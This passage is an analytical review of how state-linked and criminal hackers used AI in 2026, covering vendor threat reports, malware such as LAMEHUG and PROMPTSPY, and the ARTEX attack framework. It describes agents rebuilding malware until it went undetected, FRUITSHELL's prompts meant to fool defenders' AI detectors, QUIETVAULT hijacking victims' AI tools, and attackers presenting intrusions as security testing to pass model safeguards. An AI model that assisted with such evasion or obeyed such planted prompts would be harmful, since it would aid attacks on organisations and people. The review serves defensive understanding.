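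The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more technical work. UNC2814, a group linked to China, posed as a security professional, as APT31 had, and used Gemini to look for flaws in the built-in software of routers and similar devices. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Known vulnerabilities remain useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install fixes. Google judged that APT45's growing stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI, but did not report how many of them worked or whether the group had used any on a victim.

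In the same report, Google described a suspected Chinese group that used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents searched for vulnerabilities and checked them, apparently with little supervision. Google again reported no break-in.

According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, Google's September report covered two more China-linked groups that were trying to build automated attack frameworks. One wanted Gemini's help designing one that could observe a network and reason about what to do next. The other asked several models to write exploits and deceptive emails. The Russian group UNC5792 experimented with models in software that monitors Telegram channels, which is closer to surveillance than to hacking.

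In November, Google went much further, reporting that it had found a framework that exploited software flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The software's makers had already released fixes for these flaws. Mancini (2026), in the Hill article *Google*, quotes the company as announcing that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". But the threat level Google assigned, Stage 5, still involves at least one human operator. Presumably a person sets up the framework and chooses its purpose, and it then works unattended.

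John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that these attacks exploited unfixed problems with much greater speed and scale, but did not use groundbreaking methods. The November announcement is therefore less of a change from February than it sounds. Google also used the announcement to promote its own AI defence service, and referred to "bad actors" without distinguishing spies from criminals.

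### GTG-20006 and its targets

The most detailed case since GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 described a Russian-aligned group it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic gave no level of confidence in its attribution and said only that it was "consistent with public reporting" that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments regard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator, a Russian speaker who used the name JackPoterz, had methods and targets that fitted Russian state espionage.

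Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. This number includes organisations that the group only planned to attack or surveyed from outside. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, obscures this by writing that the campaign "hit" more than 20. The count may be too low, since Anthropic says elsewhere that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

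The confirmed thefts are still substantial. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what the company's unannounced product was. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies from a North African government technology authority.

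Because some targets were easier to reach while travelling, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It collected information about guests and tried to get them to install malware. It was most interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. Microsoft's investigators had described the same method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for it.

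The group used Claude at every stage of its work. Claude helped compile lists of people to deceive, set up the websites and emails that deceived them, ran commands on victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

GTG-20006's most important use of AI agents may have been to keep its malware hidden. When a security company recognises a piece of malware, it distributes a description of the file, and its customers' computers start blocking that file. Hackers then have to rewrite the program, which takes time and money. GTG-20006 used agents to check whether security products recognised its tools. If a product recognised a tool, the agents changed and rebuilt the tool until it went undetected.

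Anthropic argued that, "at least in theory", this shifts the burden back to defenders. It did not say how long a rebuild took or how long the new version stayed hidden. The technique works best against defences that detect known files. A system that monitors for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying every mailbox in a ministry, might still flag the theft.

Anthropic uses GTG-20006 as an example of growing autonomy, but places it in the middle of its own scale because a person made each targeting decision. Some tasks ran without anyone present, such as renewing stolen access and copying victims' cloud files on a schedule. In the automated phishing work, the operators stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

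It is hard to estimate how much AI has helped the group. If it is Midnight Blizzard, it was hacking governments long before it had AI. Anthropic says it assesses this uplift by speed, scale and depth, but it does not compare the group's victims or pace before and after the group began using Claude.

### Have individuals caught up with states?

Anthropic concluded from these cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals, and that they now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. But only one of the five main hacking cases in its report has a stated link to a government.

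| Group | Members, according to Anthropic | Link to a state | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Operators including a Russian speaker | Suspected | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone technology, identity records |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates | No sponsor named | About 50 targets, with data or access obtained from at least three |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | None stated | Login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, among other thefts |
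| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal actor | None stated | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; attacks on roughly 30 AI companies |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker | None stated | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

GTG-10007 is the hardest group to classify. Anthropic calls its work espionage, and its agents collected foreign military documents of the kind a Chinese intelligence service would want. But its members did their hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which would be odd for a state's spies. One of the students was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group could have been working for an intelligence service, hoping to sell to one, or building up experience, so it would be premature to count it as a state-linked case.

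The hacktivist's case is the best support for Anthropic's claim. Working alone, the hacktivist found and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The same person took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform and built a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement. Such a campaign would once have needed several people with different skills. Hultquist also expects AI to help small criminal groups more than states, on average. He told CyberScoop that spies may have little use for faster attacks if these are easier to detect.

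But being able to break into many organisations doesn't mean criminals can do what a state can. Criminals can take whatever they find open, and many of these intrusions began with exposed passwords or access keys. A spy usually needs a particular ministry's files and wants to keep reading them undetected for months. A ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's report left a server address and several passwords exposed, a mistake that a thief seeking a quick ransom may survive but that could ruin an espionage operation.

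Some of these attackers had prior experience. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company. Their results are better evidence of what capable people can do with Claude than of what it does for people with no experience.

Anthropic also sees only part of what states can do. It can watch a Russian group use Claude, but it can't see the zero-days, tapped telephone networks or human informants that the group's government may have. GTG-20006 had a set of iPhone exploits, and Anthropic does not say who made them or whether AI helped. States can also use AI to improve, so individuals could become much more dangerous without closing any of the gap with states.

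Anthropic itself gives reasons for caution. The attacks mostly used familiar techniques, people still chose the targets, and a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Anthropic also warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". A handful of exceptional cases can prove that a lone hacker can now run a large campaign, but not that lone hackers in general have caught up with intelligence services.

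The narrower finding still matters for attribution. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was involved, but Anthropic is right that this inference has become unreliable, so investigators now have to depend more on other clues.

### Who is missing from the reports

AI companies' threat reports leave out some hacking groups, because a company reports on a group only if the group uses its model, the company catches it, and the company decides to publish the case.

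The reports leave out groups that run open-weight models themselves, sometimes on stolen servers, and users of Chinese companies' models. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese companies' models are harder to trace because those companies don't report misuse. Lee cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their volume of attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the groups might also have hired more people. Still, TeamT5 observed activity that American AI companies could not have seen in their account records.

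Other hackers use American models through other people's accounts. The hacktivist Anthropic described worked for a month using only stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a paid AI account. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the company to come from the customer who owns it. Demand for such access is growing, and Mitchell reports that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026.

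A group may also spread its work across several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) noted that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation, which may look harmless. Because each company uses its own code names for groups, a reader who adds up their reports could also count one group twice.

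The published totals are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but this figure includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Nobody outside the company knows how many accounts it examined, and even OpenAI doesn't know how many hackers it missed. Hultquist's remark in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* is reasonable advice for network defenders, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement of how many attackers use AI.

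For the same reason, a rising count does not necessarily mean that hackers are using AI more. Suppose 50 state-linked groups misuse a company's model every year. If the company catches 10 per cent of them in the first year and 30 per cent in the second, it will report 5 groups and then 15, even though the number misusing the model has not changed. The count could also fall while the danger grew if the most capable groups moved to models they ran themselves.

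Detection has probably improved. Anthropic and Google both say they use each case to strengthen their safeguards, and Google reported that by late 2025 it better understood how misuse of Gemini led to real attacks. Hackers' shift from asking AI for advice to using it as an agent may also have helped, because when an agent carries out an intrusion, the company's records contain many of the commands and some of the stolen files. When a hacker only asks for advice, the company sees the question and has to guess what happened next. Newer cases may therefore look more serious partly because the companies can see more of each one.

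Better detection can't fully explain the change, though. No company in 2024 reported agents that rebuilt malware by themselves or searched for vulnerabilities continuously, and the models of that time could not have done this reliably. There is therefore good evidence that the most advanced users now do different things with AI, but not that their number has grown.

AI companies could make their counts more informative by having their own testers pose as state hackers and publishing the share of testers their investigators caught. If that share stayed the same while a company's number of real cases rose, the rise would be much better evidence that more hackers were using its models.

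## What investigators find in breached networks

AI companies can read what hackers asked their models to do, but they often have to guess what happened to the victims. Investigators who examine a breached network can take apart the malware, read the computers' activity logs and sometimes get into servers that the attackers used. This evidence usually shows what happened to the victim much more clearly than whether a person or a model decided on each step.

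### How investigators infer that attackers used AI

The clearest sign of AI use is malware that contacts a model. Such malware usually contains the address of an AI service, an access key and the text of its requests, so investigators can read what the attackers wanted from the model. But prompts found in malware can also mislead investigators. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described FRUITSHELL, a publicly available program whose code contains prompts meant to fool the AI systems that defenders use to detect malware. An investigator who found these prompts might wrongly conclude that FRUITSHELL itself ran on AI.

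Hackers can also use a model to write a program in advance. The finished program never contacts a model, so investigators have to judge from its style whether a model wrote it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, malware that suspected Russian groups had used against Ukrainian organisations. Both programs contained harmless code, probably added to hide the harmful part. CANFAIL had comments explaining which blocks of code did nothing, and LONGSTREAM checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. A programmer trying to hide something would be unlikely to label the decoy code, so Google concluded that a model had written it.

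A script's style is better evidence that AI wrote it when few people write that way and many hackers use AI. In an invented example, 80 per cent of the scripts AI writes for hackers contain textbook-style comments, as do 10 per cent of handwritten scripts. If AI writes 5 per cent of all hackers' scripts, a script with such comments has only a 30 per cent chance of being AI's work. If AI writes half of them, the chance is 89 per cent. The same clue can therefore become stronger over a few years as more hackers use AI. Style can also mislead investigators, because hackers can delete the comments or copy a tool that somebody else wrote with AI.

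An attacker's server may hold better evidence, because an agent needs instructions and often keeps a record of its work. ITPro describes an attack run from computers that a victim rented from a cloud provider. The attackers' instructions let an agent manage the search for vulnerabilities and deal with problems by itself. But investigators need logs to establish whether an agent followed its instructions.

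Attackers occasionally connect the two kinds of evidence themselves. In 2025, the Iranian state-sponsored group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the group's server address and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this mistake to disrupt the wider campaign.

### LAMEHUG: malware that asks a model for commands

In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found the Russian group APT28 using new malware against Ukraine. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, calls it LAMEHUG. APT28 is also known as Forest Blizzard, the military-backed group that had used OpenAI's models to research satellites. Google described the group as government-backed but did not say how confident it was.

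The program is disguised as an image generator. While the victim uses it to request pictures, it connects in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open-weight coding model, through the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It requests commands that collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

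Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The model's contribution was modest, because APT28 had already decided what to steal and written the requests into the program, and any competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. Leaving the commands out of the file may have made the malware harder to recognise, since security software often looks for suspicious ones. But it also made the malware depend on an outside service. Google thinks APT28 probably used stolen access tokens, which the service could cancel. A mistaken command from the model could also have spoiled the theft.

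It is unclear whether the attack succeeded. Google lists the malware as "observed in operations" but does not identify any victims or report how many documents APT28 obtained. New versions with better concealment kept appearing, which is some evidence that the malware was useful, but a group may also keep developing an experiment that has not yet worked.

Other malware of this kind was less advanced at the time. PROMPTFLUX, which Google could not attribute to anyone, was designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that security software would not recognise it. In the samples Google examined, the author had disabled the rewriting function, and the program could not yet break into anything.

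By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described malware that left more decisions to a model. PROMPTSPY, a spying program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. Though Google did not link PROMPTSPY to a state, its design is closer to an agent than LAMEHUG's, because the model responds to what is on the phone rather than only turning a fixed request into commands.

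### UNC6508: a model on the victim's computers

UNC6508 is a suspected Chinese espionage group that stayed undetected in North American medical research networks for more than a year. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) traces its earliest known break-in to September 2023. At one research institution, the group entered a server running REDCap, a program for managing research data, and installed malware that recorded staff passwords. More than a year later, it used stolen passwords to take over an administrator's account. It then created a rule that secretly forwarded emails containing certain words, many related to defence and technology.

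Whitsell and colleagues have high confidence that UNC6508 carried out these intrusions. They link the group to China largely because what it looked for matched the past interests of Chinese state spies. One of the words it looked for was "Chikungunya", a virus that caused an outbreak in the Chinese province of Guangdong in 2025.

The spying clearly worked, but Whitsell and colleagues do not report that AI played any part in it. The list contained several misspelt words, which the investigators took as a sign that a person maintained it.

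Evidence that UNC6508 had used AI came in September 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group published new findings about the group. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspected UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model in cloud systems it had breached. This would have given the hackers free computing power and prevented any AI company from monitoring their requests.

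ITPro combines the two findings and writes that the group attacked American medical facilities using breached cloud systems to host a model, which makes it sound as if the model helped with the medical espionage. Ticong describes the cloud activity separately, says Google only suspects UNC6508 of it, and does not say what the hackers used the model for. The hackers had certainly broken into the cloud systems, since they were running software there, but this does not show that AI helped them get in or steal anything. According to Gizmodo, Google wrote that UNC6508 "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which sounds more like a group learning to use AI than one that depends on it.

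The case also shows how easily investigators could miss this kind of AI use. A model running on a victim's computers uses a lot of processing power, so the victim may notice a larger bill or servers that nobody ordered. But research institutions routinely run heavy calculations, so staff might assume a colleague was responsible. If the hackers ran the model on their own computers, the victim would not have these clues. Whitsell told CyberScoop that UNC6508's known victims were probably only a fraction of the total, and there may also be hidden models that nobody has found.

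### The aerospace intrusion and the spread of ready-made frameworks

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using ready-made attack frameworks against real targets, including an American aerospace organisation. Programmers develop these frameworks for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a network with its owner's permission and report its weaknesses. Some frameworks are open source, so an attacker can download one and skip building it, the hardest part of GTG-1002's operation.

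The public evidence on the aerospace case is thin. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, mentions it in a single sentence, together with attacks on organisations across Asia. Otto says the frameworks Google observed included Cairn and PentAGI, but does not name a culprit or say what the attackers took. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, calls it an intrusion, which implies that the attackers got in. It would be premature to count the case as state-linked, even though foreign spies have an obvious interest in aerospace.

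AI's role is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes Google as saying that several attackers had used such frameworks for "discrete phases and specific operational tasks". This suggests the software handled parts of an intrusion and people did the rest, but the quotation covers more than the aerospace case.

Another campaign gives a better idea of what Cairn can do. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes how attackers used Cairn to break into networks. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they targeted at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at 10 of them. GTG-1002, by comparison, broke into no more than four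 of about 30. Cairn's success rate appears much higher, but the two groups attacked different organisations, and investigators may not have found every target that kept Cairn out.

Zorz calls these attackers "Chinese-speaking", a description that fits more than a billion people. *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026), apparently describing the same campaign, uses the stronger term "China-nexus", which implies a connection to China and often to its government. The attackers' use of Cairn doesn't show which description is right, because anyone can download it. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) warns that hackers already make themselves harder to identify by renting malware and sharing tools, and free attack frameworks will probably make identification even harder.

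Finding an AI tool among an attacker's files also does not prove that the tool did the damage. In a separate investigation, Unit 42 studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who used an agent based on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agent looked for targets, found tools to use against them and started attacks by itself. The hacker also attacked systems by hand, and the confirmed effects came from this manual work.

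These frameworks have become common enough to worry the US government. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to incidents involving Cairn, PentAGI, ARTEX and similar tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The only public measure of the problem is the word "numerous", because a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies had been affected.

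### North Korean groups: growing but uneven adoption

Microsoft Threat Intelligence's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) looks at how North Korean hackers use AI across their operations, whereas most investigations start with one intrusion. Microsoft found that the hackers were expanding their use of AI and that some had gone further than others.

These differences matter because "North Korean hackers use AI" could describe someone who has a model correct the English in a fake job offer or someone who has an agent search a stolen mailbox. DiMolfetta writes that Chinese and North Korean hackers have used AI to impersonate recruiters, analyse stolen information and spread through networks. Impersonating recruiters helps hackers deceive people, and analysing stolen information happens after the theft. Only spreading through networks is part of the hands-on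 work inside a victim's systems.

One North Korean group has tried to keep its AI use private. Paubox, an email company relaying reporting by The Register, says the group ran models on servers it controlled and experimented with a coding assistant. The group also tested a method that lets a model search a private collection of documents before answering a question. This could help spies make sense of stolen files, but it also has many ordinary uses. The group has targeted government agencies, think tanks and academics for years. Researchers found no sign that it had begun training its own models.

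How far a group has adopted AI does not show how much harm it does. A group that uses AI only to write messages could steal more than one that has built an elaborate system of agents. Differences between groups could still help researchers estimate uplift. If the groups that adopted AI fastest also increased their thefts fastest, that would be evidence that AI was helping, but not proof, because a group that is gaining money and staff might both adopt AI sooner and steal more.

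### When hackers use the victim's own AI

Attackers can use AI tools already installed on a victim's computer instead of supplying their own model. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described QUIETVAULT, a program that steals the access tokens programmers use on the code-sharing services GitHub and NPM. It also prompts the infected computer's AI tools to search the machine for other secrets. Google lists QUIETVAULT as used in real operations but does not name a culprit.

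Companies often give AI tools access to files, messages or other programs, and an attacker who controls a tool may get the same access. The attacker's use of the tool could also confuse investigators, because the requests to the model come from software that the victim installed and uses every day.

The AI tool made the theft worse if it recognised secrets that the thieves would have missed with an ordinary search for words such as "password". Otherwise, it was merely convenient.

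### Two firsts with no known link to a state

Two notable discoveries of 2026 involve attackers with no proven ties to a government. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had found a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check many systems require after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers. The criminals would still have needed a valid username and password to use the exploit.

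Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so its evidence of AI use came from the exploit itself. The script had tutorial-style explanations throughout, an unusually tidy layout, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Security specialists give such scores to known vulnerabilities, but a criminal has little reason to invent one for a secret flaw.

Google had high confidence that AI helped the criminals both find the flaw and exploit it. The script's style is good evidence that a model wrote it, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. To support its claim that AI helped find the flaw, Google pointed out that it was a mistake in the program's logic. Models are better at noticing such mistakes than conventional scanning software is. Skilled people notice them too, so the type of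 flaw makes it more likely, but not certain, that AI helped find it.

It is also unclear whether the criminals ever used the exploit. In its summary, Google first described them as "using" it, then wrote that they had "planned to use it" in a mass attack. Google warned the software's maker and thinks this may have stopped the criminals. The case is therefore evidence of what criminals could develop with AI, but it doesn't show that they carried out a successful attack.

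Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the increase, but the total does not show how many of the flaws AI models found. Defenders may also have become better at detecting these attacks.

The second discovery is the automated framework that Google announced in November 2026. When a software maker releases a fix, the framework's agents compare the old code with the new, identify the flaw, write an exploit and run it against organisations that have not installed the fix. Google said this was the first time attackers had automated both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop".

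Google's investigators identified the operators only as Russian speakers. Otto explains that the investigators relied on Russian comments in the code, including a note on where to enter access keys. This is weaker evidence than it once was, since a model can write comments in any language its user chooses. Even if the operators did speak Russian, they could be criminals. Data on one of their servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, which do not obviously suggest espionage.

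The victims' data suggests that at least some attacks worked, though Otto does not say how many victims there were. An exploit written quickly may not work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

The framework's speed also made it less stealthy, and it left many traces. Investigators are therefore more likely to discover attacks like this one than attacks by a state-linked group that uses a model slowly and hides its traces.

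## The ARTEX attacks of 2026

In July 2026, a Chinese security engineer published ARTEX, a free attack framework for testing networks. Criminals and state-linked groups were soon using it against real targets. By early December, US officials suspected that hackers tied to China had used it to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The evidence about how ARTEX works and what hackers have done with it to private companies is fairly good, but public information about the government breaches comes mostly from officials who talked to one newspaper.

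### How a testing tool reached state hackers

The engineer posted the code on GitHub under the name Autumn-27. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, identifies the engineer as Li Puhua and dates the release to August. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, Li released the code in July and hackers were misusing it by August. Li said the software was for authorised tests within agreed limits, but it works the same way without the network owner's consent.

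A user gives ARTEX a goal in ordinary language. AI agents that specialise in different tasks then turn the goal into commands and carry them out, with little further input from the user. The commands mostly run existing penetration-testing tools.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or China's DeepSeek and Kimi. On attacker-controlled installations, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's "Flash" models. The FBI thinks attackers liked these models because they combined ability with low cost and lacked visible safeguards when users presented the work as security testing.

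The FBI calls the agents "super intelligence", a term it uses in its alerts as another name for AI. The FBI does not mean systems more capable than people, which worry many researchers who study existential risk.

ARTEX is hard to control because it is separate from the model it uses. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but an ARTEX user who loses access to Claude can switch to DeepSeek or run an open-weight model privately. ARTEX also becomes more capable whenever someone connects a better model, without any change to its code.

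Some attackers avoid paying for the model. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal the keys that give access to AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more. In another campaign, attackers tried to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges with faked live video. Greig quotes Amazon describing the key thieves as "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups". Both campaigns look like crime for profit, so "Chinese-nexus" should not be read as "state-linked" here. The use of a Chinese model is even weaker evidence of a link to Beijing, because cheap models appeal to hackers everywhere.

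### State users and criminal users

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (25 November 2026) names six groups that have used the framework. Microsoft gives names ending in "Typhoon" to Chinese state groups and names ending in "Sleet" to North Korean ones. It uses "Storm" and a number for groups it is still studying, so a group with that label could be either spies or thieves.

| Group | Link to a state, according to Microsoft | Reported use of ARTEX |
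|---|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon | Chinese state-backed | Surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | North Korean state-sponsored | The same kinds of work |
| Storm-0940 | Chinese state-backed | An attack on the software company ConnectWise and its customers |
| Storm-3358 | None stated; the group wants money | Attacks on financial organisations from October |

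Five of the six groups are therefore state-linked, but this does not mean most ARTEX users are. Microsoft may find well-known state groups easier to recognise, or think them more important to publicise.

Salt Typhoon was highly capable long before ARTEX existed. According to Greig (2026), in the Record article *Microsoft*, US agencies believe the group broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. Microsoft says the six groups it lists used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing. The list is good evidence that state hackers adopted the tool quickly, but not that ARTEX helped them break into systems they could not have reached otherwise.

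There may be other state-linked users. The security company CrowdStrike has tied an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda, according to ThreatRoundup's news summary *FBI* (2026). CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China. Vapor Panda could be a seventh group or one of Microsoft's six under another name, since the two companies name groups differently.

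Storm-3358 is the clearest criminal case. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes the group as financially motivated. Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* attributes the attacks on South Korean financial institutions to the same group. The FBI reports that the attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The public record shows no such confirmed loss to identifiable victims for most of the state-linked cases.

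### What the FBI's figures measure

Hackers broke into ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, to reach its customers. This is called a supply-chain attack. According to the FBI, it "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", the largest number in the FBI's alert. A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service.

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX to speed up the break-in and then misused credentials that let programs, rather than people, log in to customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

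Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* describes the FBI's figure as attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants. An attempt can fail, and a hacker who signs in may find nothing worth stealing, so the figure is better evidence of how many organisations the attack put at risk than of how many lost data. It also depends on how many customers the hackers could reach through ConnectWise. Someone with the same credentials but no AI could have written a script to try every tenant, although ARTEX may have helped the group get the credentials sooner.

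The FBI also reported that some intrusions took less than three hours from the choice of a target to privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers. According to Greig, Canadian officials described similar incidents in cloud systems. Microsoft has written that ARTEX can gain lasting privileged access "in a matter of minutes".

These times are from successful attacks, and probably from the quickest of them. Suppose hackers attack 100 organisations, fail against 95, succeed against three after several days, and succeed against the other two in less than three hours. The FBI's statement would be true of that campaign, even though most of the attacks failed. Working out the uplift would also require the success rate and the time that skilled people take against similar targets.

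The three-hour figure also leaves out the work of finding, copying and understanding the useful files.

### The breaches of US agencies

On 24 November, The New York Times and the trade publication Nextgov reported a breach of a computer system that American intelligence agencies use. According to Greig, the breach affected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Early signs pointed to China. On 4 December, the Times reported that officials had become more confident of the link to China, and that China-linked hackers using ARTEX had probably also attacked the FBI and the Agriculture Department (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

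Dozens of outlets could repeat the December story without adding independent evidence. One of them, EconoTimes, said in *Report Says Chinese-Linked Hackers Likely Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the Times report.

Officials were more certain about some breaches than others. They were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had entered the intelligence system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The other two targets were the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database police nationwide use to look up criminal records. For those, Constantin writes only that some officials and experts thought China-linked hackers were likely responsible. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reports that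 some of the intrusions were still unconfirmed.

"Quite confident" is not one of the confidence levels American intelligence analysts use in formal reports, and officials speaking to a journalist don't have to use those levels. The public can't tell whether the phrase reflects an intercepted message from the hackers' superiors, for example, or only a resemblance to earlier Chinese attacks.

Headlines also differ on how secret the systems were. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* also carried a headline calling the CIA and FBI systems "classified". AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) used the vaguer word "sensitive". Fuller accounts, including Inquisitr's and Faisal's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (2026), describe the intelligence system as unclassified. Nextgov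 had used the same word in its November headline. According to Inquisitr, analysts used the system for open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources such as news reports and social media.

The difference matters because governments usually keep classified networks apart from the public internet, which makes them much harder to break into. An unclassified system can still be valuable to a foreign spy. If it contains analysts' searches, for example, those could show which people and companies the United States is watching. But nobody has said publicly what the hackers took, and the Times reported that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

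The government has officially confirmed less than its officials told the Times. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the alert about "numerous" incidents involving such tools, does not name the federal agencies affected or blame a country. Greig lists the CIA, the FBI, the Agriculture Department, the Treasury and the federal courts among the many government bodies that disclosed breaches in the weeks before that alert. Disclosing a breach does not by itself confirm that ARTEX or China was involved, so it would be a mistake to count every breach on that list as an ARTEX attack.

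On 5 December, the day after the Times story, the FBI warned in a public announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against government, law enforcement and other sectors. ThreatRoundup points out that the November alert had not listed law enforcement as a target. The addition fits the reported breach of the crime database, but the FBI again did not name any victims or accuse any state. It may know much more than it has published, since it is both an investigator and a reported victim.

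Some of the evidence comes from outside the government. SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, gave the Times research based on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented, according to Constantin. The server could be good evidence of how the attacks worked, but it is less likely to show who ordered them. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first to use a better tool. This pattern makes the attribution more plausible but is not evidence about these breaches.

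China's embassy in Washington called Anthropic's accusation over the 2025 campaign a smear. A government would probably say this whether or not it was responsible, so such denials are weak evidence either way. But ARTEX makes attribution harder, because investigators who recognise the tool may still not know who used it.

The officials' account is plausible, and the case for Chinese involvement seems stronger for the breach of the intelligence system than for the other two. But Faisal overstates the evidence by calling the intrusions one of the clearest signs that AI is "doing the heavy lifting in state-linked espionage". Officials said that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, but not how much of the work it did.

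### Why removing the code did not stop its spread

On 8 October, Li took the code off GitHub and denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. By then it had been public for about ten weeks, and an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it. The removal prevented further downloads from Li's page but didn't affect copies people already had.

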